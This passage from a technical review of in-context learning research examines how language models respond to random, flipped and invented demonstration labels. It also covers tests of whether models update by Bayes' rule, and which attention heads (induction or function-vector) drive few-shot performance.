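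|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

A loss of 0.51 nats means the right answer became about 40% less probable (geometric mean). Accuracy on film reviews often changed much less. The near-zero values in the last column are mostly for models that did little better than guessing on that task even with correct labels.

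Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min's team missed the effect because they measured only accuracy and F1, stopped at 16 demonstrations, used mostly small models, and included tasks where scores may have been close to chance. All four reasons fit the data, but the 16-demonstration limit matters most here. The harm from random labels grew as the prompt got longer, so a test with 16 demonstrations can't show how a model responds to labels with 100.

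They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, using private messages between two of the researchers. The model had to identify who wrote each message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the Llama 2 models improved with more demonstrations. A model may well have learned in training how to identify authors in general, but it could learn which of these two people wrote in which style only from the labels.

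### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes that demonstrations help in two ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it already knows about it, which works even with random labels. In task learning, the model learns a new link between inputs and labels. Replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols tests task learning.

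In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but that accuracy did not improve with more demonstrations or larger models. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved steadily with more demonstrations. This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Random labels hardly hurt a small model with a short prompt because it relies mostly on recognition, whereas a large model with a long prompt also learns from the labels, including wrong ones.

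The same pattern appears in recent models that read images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave Qwen3-VL models 32 demonstrations of simple visual tasks with shuffled labels. The 235-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. For the large model, demonstrations with shuffled labels were much worse than none, the reverse of what Min and colleagues found for most of their models.

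The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured both at successive points in pretraining and found that they compete. The model was worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

### Flipped and invented labels

With flipped labels, every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review is labeled "positive", so the demonstrations contradict the usual meaning of the labels. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations would therefore score below 50%.

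When the demonstrated labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels on most queries but did not reverse all its answers. Small models stayed close to their usual answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training.

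Kossen and colleagues dispute this. The models in their tests also followed flipped labels more often than chance, but they remained much less certain than with normal labels, and more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. For Llama 2 70B on news topics, entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability) was 1.00 nat higher with flipped labels. The maximum entropy with four topics is 1.39 nats.

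The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Wei's team counted answers, and a model can change its answer while still giving the old one substantial probability. The claim that the old preference can never be overcome is less secure, because the context windows of 2023 limited the length of Kossen's prompts. Liu cites later work by Agarwal and colleagues in which many-shot prompts overcame biases from training.

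Invented labels, such as "foo" and "bar", don't conflict with the preferences a model learned in training. When Wei and colleagues used them, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot. Large models also gained more from each extra demonstration. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version was well above it. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones. One would expect this order if the preference from training helps with normal labels, is absent for arbitrary ones, and interferes with flipped ones.

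Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with invented labels by 9.6 points. But when the labels were flipped, no tuned PaLM model scored below chance against the original labels, as it would have if it had consistently followed the flipped ones. The same training can therefore make a model better at learning new labels and less likely to reverse familiar ones.

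Using invented labels doesn't completely separate learning a task from recognising a familiar one. In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B film reviews with unrelated labels and found the directions along which its internal vectors varied most. In the middle layers, these directions corresponded to words such as "happy" and "sad", though neither was a label. The model had apparently recognised that the task was about sentiment and only had to learn the new labels. About 5% of attention heads connected the labels to the query, and performance fell by 90% when the researchers switched those heads' attention between the classes.

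### Late layers change the answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, decoded a prediction from each layer of a model, as the logit lens does, and compared prompts whose demonstrations had correct and incorrect labels. The two kinds of prompt gave similar accuracy in the early layers. Their accuracy diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with incorrect labels kept falling. When the labels are incorrect, predictions decoded from an intermediate layer therefore seem to be more accurate than the model's final output.

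The researchers traced part of the fall to "false induction heads", which are heads in late layers that attend to the wrong labels in the prompt and copy them. Removing these heads reduced the fall, which is stronger evidence than the decoded predictions alone.

Halawi and colleagues call the effect "overthinking", which suggests that the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. With flipped labels, the model may instead be classifying the sentence normally and then swapping the result, which would require the normal answer to appear first. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar two-step process for off-by-one addition, where every sum in the prompt is one too high. The model computes a first result, then uses the demonstrations to determine how to change it. The paper argues that false demonstrations also lead the model to work in these two steps.

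### One label throughout

The most extreme results come from Liu's May 2026 experiments. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". Accuracy fell drastically when all eight demonstrations had the label that was wrong for the query, such as "cat" when the correct answer was "dog".

| Model | One label throughout | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
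| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

The scores cover only queries whose answer is the missing label, so a model that always outputs "cat" gets 0%. Three other tasks gave similar results, and Pythia-1B still scored 0% with 16 demonstrations.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% to 0% when the number of "cat" labels rose from seven to eight. The 42% may be an average over prompts with very different accuracies. In another of Liu's tests, a single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and had no effect when it came first. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, its accuracy with seven "cat" labels depends mainly on the position of the one demonstration not labeled "cat".

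To find where the collapse happens, Liu copied the attention outputs of three of Pythia-1B's 16 layers from a prompt with balanced labels into the misleading prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced prompt, a recovery of 98.4%. The average recovery across all 560 possible sets of three layers was 18%. In Llama-3.2-1B, recovering 89% took five layers. These layers can carry the difference between the prompts, but the copied outputs may just contain the better answer that other parts of the model had already computed.

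The test sets were small, with ten items per class in the basic set-up. Many of the hundreds of observations reuse the same items, with the same eight demonstrations in a different order. The drop from 86% to 0% is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences between layers or models are less certain.

Much of the collapse could be a simple shift towards one label, which contextual calibration removes. Calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the dog-and-cat task from 0% to 60%. The same model scored only 56% with balanced labels and no calibration, yet Liu counts the 40 points still missing after calibration as a deeper failure.

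### Is this evidence against Bayes?

Liu also gave models eight demonstrations labeled with the nonsense words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on these words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that, on the Bayesian view, such labels fit no known task, so the model should fall back on sensible answers. Liu concludes that models instead treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers and retrieve one from it.

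Uniform labels are no difficulty for the Bayesian view, as the paper itself grants, since they point to a constant-answer task. Even the sudden step at the eighth label fits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a learner considers two tasks:

- **Always "cat":** this task produces "cat" 99% of the time.
- **Name the animal:** this task produces "cat" and "dog" equally often, and is ten times as probable to begin with.

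| Labels in the prompt | Evidence for always "cat" (nats) | Log-odds after the prior | Probability of always "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 "cat", 1 "dog" | +0.9 | −1.4 | 0.19 |
| 8 "cat" | +5.5 | +3.2 | 0.96 |

A single "dog" is very unlikely under the first task, so replacing it with "cat" shifts the log-odds by ln 99, or 4.6 nats. That is enough to produce a jump as sharp as the one in Qwen3-8B.

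The nonsense labels look like a harder case, but a learner that is unsure which words count as answers would behave in much the same way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) models in-context learning with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent beliefs about the shares of several outcomes, and argues that the results with flipped and unrelated labels are consistent with it. In its simplest form, the prediction after n demonstrations is

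P(word) = (α × starting probability + times seen as a label) / (α + n)

where α is the weight of the starting belief, measured in demonstrations. With n = 8 and α = 8, half the probability goes to the words in the prompt. Values of α between about 4 and 11 cover Liu's whole range of 42 to 67%.

This learner would also give "dog" almost no probability, because "dog" had almost none before any demonstrations. In a four-way version of the task that added birds and fish, three models gave the right animal a probability of at most 0.2% when the prompt had no demonstrations, but they still ranked it above the other animals on at least 80% of queries. The low probability of "dog" after nonsense labels therefore doesn't show that the labels suppressed it, and Liu doesn't report whether "dog" was still more probable than "cat".

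The simple formula fails when every label is the same nonsense word. Models gave that word a probability above 92%, which the formula can match only with an α below 0.7. To assign such a high probability, a learner would have to infer from the repetition that the task has few possible answers. That inference is reasonable, but it was added to the explanation after the result was known.

Liu's four-way task tests more directly whether models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers. When the only labels in the prompt were "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" an average probability of 0.345 on queries about dogs, and Qwen3-8B gave it 0.409, but Pythia-1B gave it 0.035. So at least two models can give substantial probability to a label that was not demonstrated when the demonstrated labels suggest a sensible task. Task recognition predicts this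 result, which counts against strict retrieval from a list.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would compute the right answer in the middle layers and then discard it. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the layers compute the final probabilities. A model that averages its predictions over tasks needs each task's answer before it can weight them, so the right answer in the middle layers could be one term of the average.

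### The kind of answer and the particular pairing

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, used activation patching to try to separate two parts of in-context learning. The schema is the kind of answer the task calls for, such as a sport. The binding is a specific pair, such as Tim with basketball.

To move the schema, Kim ran a model on four demonstrations that paired names with foods, then copied the output of a late MLP at the query into a prompt that paired names with sports. The model's probabilities shifted towards food words in 100% of trials. To move a binding, Kim copied the whole residual stream at the query from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

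Kim concludes that the model handles schema and binding by separate mechanisms. This fits other evidence, including Liu's finding that demonstrations labelled "very positive" or "very negative" make models begin with "very" regardless of which label is more common. But the 100% and 62% success rates aren't comparable. A schema transfer succeeded if a group of 50 food words gained probability, whereas a binding transfer had to make one exact word the top answer. The two tests also patched different things. Showing that the mechanisms are separate would require one intervention that transfers the schema without the binding and another that transfers the binding without the schema, both scored in the same way.

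Kim also reports that failed bindings come from copying the wrong demonstration and never from the model's prior answer. This claim is based on 11 failures in one model, eight of which matched another demonstration. It is also unclear how the prior affects binding, because one table gives a success rate of 83.3% for pairs the model already favoured and 41.7% for the rest, while a later passage reverses the figures.

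Binding in this sense is also narrower than task learning. Tim is already in the prompt, so the model only has to look him up. In Kossen's authorship task, the model had to apply what it learned to messages it had never seen.

### When labels matter, and how to settle the rest

Labels matter least when a small model gets a few demonstrations of a familiar task with its usual label words. They matter more as the number of demonstrations grows and the model gets larger, at least while the model can do the task. The model can't do without them when the label words are arbitrary or the classes are new. Min's result holds for the first case, which is very different from most many-shot prompts to current models.

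Researchers still disagree about whether a model draws its answer from the demonstrated labels, recognises the task from them, or learns from how they are paired with the inputs. Liu's "cat", "bird" and "fish" prompts could be extended to decide this. One prompt would pair each label with the right animal, and the other would contain the same labels in shuffled order. The query in both would describe a dog.

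| If the model | "Dog" with correct pairs | "Dog" with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Draws only from the labels shown | Low | Low |
| Recognises the task from the label words | High | High |
| Needs the pairs to infer the task | High | Low |

Running both prompts with four to several hundred demonstrations, in models of several sizes from one family, would show whether the answer changes as the number of demonstrations grows. The experiment would need to record both the probability of "dog" and the margin between "dog" and another missing animal, such as "horse". A fair test of the Bayesian view would also require first estimating the prior from other prompts, such as those with one label throughout.

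## Do models update by Bayes' rule or fit new functions?

The Bayesian and learning accounts often predict the same answers, as they did on Akyürek's noisy regression problems. But Bayes' rule limits how predictions can change as data arrives, whatever the prior, and a model that only fits functions need not stay within those limits. The strict Bayesian view also predicts failure on tasks that were not in the training data.

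### Imagined coin flips

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails. Heads, tails, heads would be the same evidence about the bias, so the prediction for the next flip shouldn't depend on the order. Statisticians call data exchangeable when every ordering of it is equally probable. Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that treats an endless series of flips as exchangeable makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias.

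Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is easier to test. Under this property, data that a model imagines should not, on average, change its prediction. Suppose a Bayesian starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees three heads and one tail. The predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) = 4/6, or about 0.67. If the Bayesian imagines one more flip, drawn from that prediction, and updates on it, the new prediction will on average still be 4/6.

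- With probability 2/3 the imagined flip is heads, and the prediction rises to 5/7.
- With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the prediction falls to 4/7.

The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. If the average had changed, the Bayesian would have learned about the coin from a guess.

The property must hold under any prior, so proposing a different prior can't explain a failure. Passing the test proves much less, because a model that only retrieves could also pass. For example, a predictor that copies a randomly chosen earlier flip would give heads a probability of 0.75 here, and its average prediction after an imagined flip would also be 0.75.

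### The martingale test on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the main coin experiment, they gave each model 50 flips and had it generate many continuations of 25 or 100 flips. They compared these with continuations from a Bayesian predictor.

With coin flips, the easiest case, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor on short continuations, though GPT-4 often did not. On long continuations, the predictions drifted and violations were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task about symptoms and diseases that was written in words.

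If a model updates by Bayes' rule, its uncertainty should shrink predictably as the prompt includes more coin flips. The share of heads will vary between the continuations it generates, and this spread should roughly halve each time the number of flips in the prompt quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt contained few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it.

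Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their weakest evidence comes from long continuations, where small errors accumulate because the model reads its own output. If each generated flip had a 1% chance of going wrong, 22% of the 25-flip continuations would contain an error, and 63% of the 100-flip ones. The demonstrations in an ordinary many-shot prompt come from outside the model, so drift over 100 generated flips is a poor guide to how the model responds to 100 real ones. The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence for their conclusion.

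The timing of the drift also depends on the task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly while its earlier answers stayed in the context. The average prediction drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, the reverse of the pattern with coins. The martingale property requires a stable average, but a stable average doesn't guarantee the property, and a model that had started copying its earlier answers would also look stable.

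### Learning from real flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied how real coin flips in the prompt change a model's predictions. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning changed their predictions little when told what percentage of the time a coin lands heads, and they generally kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Demonstrations worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's probability of heads.

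The researchers then switched coins partway through, taking the first 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The models adapted to the switch faster than a Bayesian who weights all flips equally. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a discount factor, which multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence each time a new flip arrives. The last column below is 1 / (1 − factor), the most evidence such a learner can hold, measured in flips.

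| Model | Discount factor | Most evidence held (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but the discount is large. With a factor of 0.88, the learner would be hardly more certain after a thousand flips than after twenty. Forgetting is sensible when the coin changes, though, and a Bayesian who suspected a switch would also favour recent flips. Factors fitted to sequences from a single coin would test ordinary updating more fairly.

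In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did use single coins, giving seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 70 billion parameters) 100 flips one at a time. The predictions moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close to 50%, and large ones often overshot, moving towards 0 or 100% when the Bayesian prediction was far from either. Forgetting old flips can't explain the overshooting, because it makes predictions more erratic without pushing their average beyond the true share of heads. So some models get the size of the update wrong, in addition to any recency bias.

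### The cost of order effects

In reply to the martingale results, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are sensitive to order and measure how much this costs. The cost is the extra negative log-likelihood compared with a Bayesian predictor, in bits. It splits into two parts:

average cost of one ordering = cost of the order-averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

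Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.5, and the model predicts 0.6 after one ordering of the flips and 0.4 after another. The average matches the Bayesian prediction, so the first part is zero, but the model's prediction after either ordering is about 0.03 bits worse than the Bayesian one.

The measured costs were about this small. After 256 flips, a single ordering cost 0.020 bits in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 in the 14-billion-parameter version. With four possible symbols instead of two, the costs were 0.039 and 0.022. (These figures use only the permitted symbols and mix in 1% of uniform guessing.)

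A close match after 256 flips is weak evidence for Bayes' rule, since by then simple counting gives almost the same prediction. Chlon and colleagues therefore also looked at short sequences. After seeing one of four possible symbols, a predictor that uses observed frequencies gives the other three zero probability. The models gave them substantial probability, as a Bayesian would. But adding one to every count before computing the frequencies removes nearly all of the difference between this predictor and the models. That rule is Bayesian, with a uniform prior, and a model could follow it by counting, without representing a hypothesis about the source.

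A model's predictions depend on the order of the demonstrations because of the way it encodes position. Restarting the position numbers at each demonstration made Qwen2.5-7B's predictions vary about 21 times less between orderings and reduced their accuracy only slightly. On a task where the first demonstration was the relevant one, the same change made predictions worse, raising the negative log-likelihood from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Order matters in most text, so a model that ignored it would be worse at predicting text.

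Outside coin problems, the benefit of averaging over orderings varies. On exam questions with eight demonstrations, averaging over 16 orderings improved the negative log-likelihood by only 0.002 nats. When the prompt contained a set of evidence passages, averaging improved it by 0.104 nats for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that averaging over orderings makes predictions look more Bayesian. But averaging can't correct an error that every ordering shares, such as the overshooting in large models.

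### Which Bayesian claims survive

Models do not output the exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data on every prompt. Some come close to a Bayesian predictor on simple counting problems, especially when researchers average over orderings. The Bayesian scaling law and Bigelow's belief model still describe averages over many prompts.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented worlds in which they had to identify a protein class from a series of measurements. Without written reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and with code they could approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. These results show that current models can do Bayesian inference when they work step by step, but not that the forward pass treats demonstrations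 that way.

### How many training tasks does a model need?

To study new tasks, researchers need to know exactly which tasks a model has already seen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore trained small Transformers on a fixed list of linear functions. They varied the length of the list from a few functions to about a million. Each function had eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy demonstrations of one function.

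They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the list and averages its functions, giving each a weight proportional to

e^(−total squared error / 2σ²)

where the error is the function's error on the demonstrations and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which allows for every possible function.

A made-up example with one weight shows how they differ. The list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, but the prompt comes from a new function with slope 2.4. Every demonstration has input 1 and output 2.4, and σ² is 0.25.

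| Demonstrations | Slope by memorising | Slope by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.36 |

The memorising predictor ends up putting all its probability on the nearest function on its list, which is wrong, and more demonstrations can't correct the error. Ridge regression's estimates start too low because its prior favours small slopes, but they approach the right answer as demonstrations are added.

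With up to about 64 training functions, the Transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of functions grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave it more training examples of each function. With 1,024 to 16,384 functions, this moved the model towards memorising, but from 32,768 functions on, it made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. They therefore place a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions.

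When tested on functions halfway between two on the list, a model trained on 32 functions did no better than the memorising predictor, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression. In larger problems, the threshold grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, reaching roughly 65,000 functions for 32 inputs, whereas a list covering the whole space of functions would have to grow exponentially.

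Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the model departs from the best Bayesian predictor for its training tasks. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, but with a broader prior. The experiment therefore refutes only the strict Bayesian view, in which the prior covers just the tasks seen in training.

### Fit against complexity

It is puzzling that training should ever produce the generalising predictor, since memorising fits the training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so it is more complex, and neural networks tend to find simpler solutions first. Their model applies Bayes' rule to training itself, with the two predictors as the competing hypotheses:

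log-odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks.
- ΔK is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimate this by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, then raising the two sizes to a fitted power, β, before comparing them.
- α and γ are also fitted, and set how quickly the advantage in loss accumulates. (They are separate from the α and γ in Bigelow's equation.)

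The log-odds give a probability p, and the Transformer's predicted output is p times the memorising prediction plus (1 − p) times the generalising one. With made-up values of α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20, the log-odds are 0.1√N − 20. The generalising predictor has more weight for the first 40,000 training steps, and the memorising predictor has more after that. If a longer list of tasks doubled ΔK to 40, the switch would come after 160,000 steps.

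Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on urns, linear regression and a classification problem, fitting α, β and γ for each set-up. Across 72 combinations of problem and model settings, its predictions closely matched the Transformers' outputs. The average R² was 0.97 for regression, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. The equation also correctly predicted that the switch to memorising comes disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, though the last two measured switches came later than predicted. Models with wider MLPs memorised more, and the equation fits this with a smaller penalty for complexity.

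This account conflicts with the results of Raventós and colleagues, who trained small models above the threshold for two million steps and saw no return to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models on the urn problem kept moving slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, so the apparent threshold could be a very long delay. Later theoretical papers also disagree. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a general solution that appears first and then gives way to a specialised one, with the general solution lasting longer when tasks are more varied. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise treats generalising as an unfinished stage of memorising. But *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that a model never memorises above a critical task diversity.

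### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

The close fit doesn't show that a Transformer contains two Bayesian predictors and averages them, because a model could produce the same curve by solving the regression equations directly or by taking gradient steps, as in von Oswald's construction. The fit was also measured on sequences from the training tasks, but the dispute is about new tasks.

Researchers can't calculate the memorising prediction for a large language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data. A task's novelty is also a matter of degree, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that in-context learning can't work on tasks wholly unrelated to training.

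A better test would adapt the halfway functions to language. Researchers could choose two rules that a model already follows after a few demonstrations, such as scoring reviews for positivity and scoring them for formality. A new rule would combine the two scores with randomly chosen weights, say 0.7 and 0.3, and the prompts would contain from four to several hundred demonstrations of it. The model's error should keep falling if it can fit a new function, but level off if it only selects between the familiar rules, as its answers settle on the nearer one (see the memorising column above).

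To run this test, researchers would have to state the candidate rules and their priors beforehand, average over orderings of the demonstrations, and prevent written reasoning, since a reasoning model could work out the weights explicitly. They would also have to score the model's answers instead of relying on probes, because *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open models could encode new meanings defined in the prompt and still struggle to use them.

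If the error fell, that would rule out the model selecting from the stated rules, but a Bayesian could reply that the prior included every weighted combination of them. That reply is fair if made before the experiment, because such a broad prior also predicts how quickly the error should fall.

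## Which attention heads carry the effect?

On the retrieval view, few-shot performance comes from induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it. On the task-vector view, it comes from the heads that produce the function vector. Researchers have tested these views by removing heads, and have reached opposite conclusions. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that about thirty induction heads were essential to Llama-3-8B on some tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) covers twelve other models and reports that removing induction heads did little harm in the larger ones, as long as the best function-vector heads were kept.

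### Two scores that overlap

Yin and Steinhardt measured each head's induction score by giving the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

Todd and colleagues used the function-vector score to choose heads. It measures how much a head's average output on correct prompts restores the right answer when the demonstrated answers are shuffled.

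The induction score measures where a head attends in text that has no task, while the function-vector score measures how the head's output affects a few-shot answer. A head can score high on both. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five, the two top groups overlapped by only 5 to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

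Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is 20 heads, and a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks roughly between 50th and 100th. Because induction and function-vector scores are correlated, an experimenter who removes the 100 best induction heads will probably remove many function-vector heads too, and could attribute the damage to the wrong kind of head.

### The case for induction heads

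Crosbie and Shutova removed the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and did not control for this overlap. In one task, the model had to answer "foo" for alternating letters, such as "X H X H", and "bar" for random letters. In another, "foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and no demonstration shared a word with the query. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, with chance at 50%.

| Task and shots | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
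|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 5 | 67.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 62.6% |
| Letters, 10 | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, 5 | 83.1% | 51.6% | 56.9% | 78.8% |
| Word pairs, 10 | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

For the third column of results, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This caused most of the performance drop seen when the heads were removed on letter tasks, and more than half of it on word pairs, so the attention pattern matters. The result doesn't show which kind of head is responsible, because function-vector heads also collect information from the demonstrated answers, and blocking attention to those answers would disable them too.

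### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. They tested each model with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. They then replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the heads with averages across tasks.

The first experiments did not account for the overlap between function-vector heads and induction heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. The curves for function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

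They then repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still caused a large drop. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, but the advantage of function-vector heads grew with model size. Setting the removed heads' outputs to zero, or replacing them with those of random heads, gave similar results.

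Removing induction heads may have caused only a small drop because other heads compensated. But if induction heads were an equally good backup for function-vector heads, removing the function-vector heads would also have done little harm. The larger drop from removing them is therefore good evidence that these models rely more on heads with high function-vector scores.

This result is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the comparison favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score ranks heads by their effect on few-shot answers, so it is likely to find heads that matter for those answers, however they work. The induction score ranks heads by their attention on random tokens. Scoring heads on some tasks and testing them on others prevents overfitting to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

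### Two meanings of in-context learning

Part of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt got nearly the opposite result when they switched to Olsson's measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

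The token-loss difference can fall while a model improves. Suppose the loss is 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.0 at token 500, a difference of 1.0. If further training lowers these to 3.4 and 2.7, the model is better at both positions, but the difference is only 0.7. In the models that Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained for *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, few-shot performance rose during training while the token-loss difference fell.

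Kapl and colleagues also repeated the ablations with exclusions on three new models of about three billion parameters. One was ordinary, one started shallow and grew by copying its own layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for ten-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. The replication is valuable because the models are newer and differ in how they were built.

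The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads still varied with the architecture. When the researchers removed larger shares of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing at later positions and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models. Induction heads might therefore matter more in many-shot prompts, which are long, but the few-shot ablations used only ten demonstrations and can't confirm this.

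### Induction heads that change during training

Some function-vector heads also seem to develop from induction heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared by about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then declined. They found no heads that changed from high function-vector scores to high induction scores.

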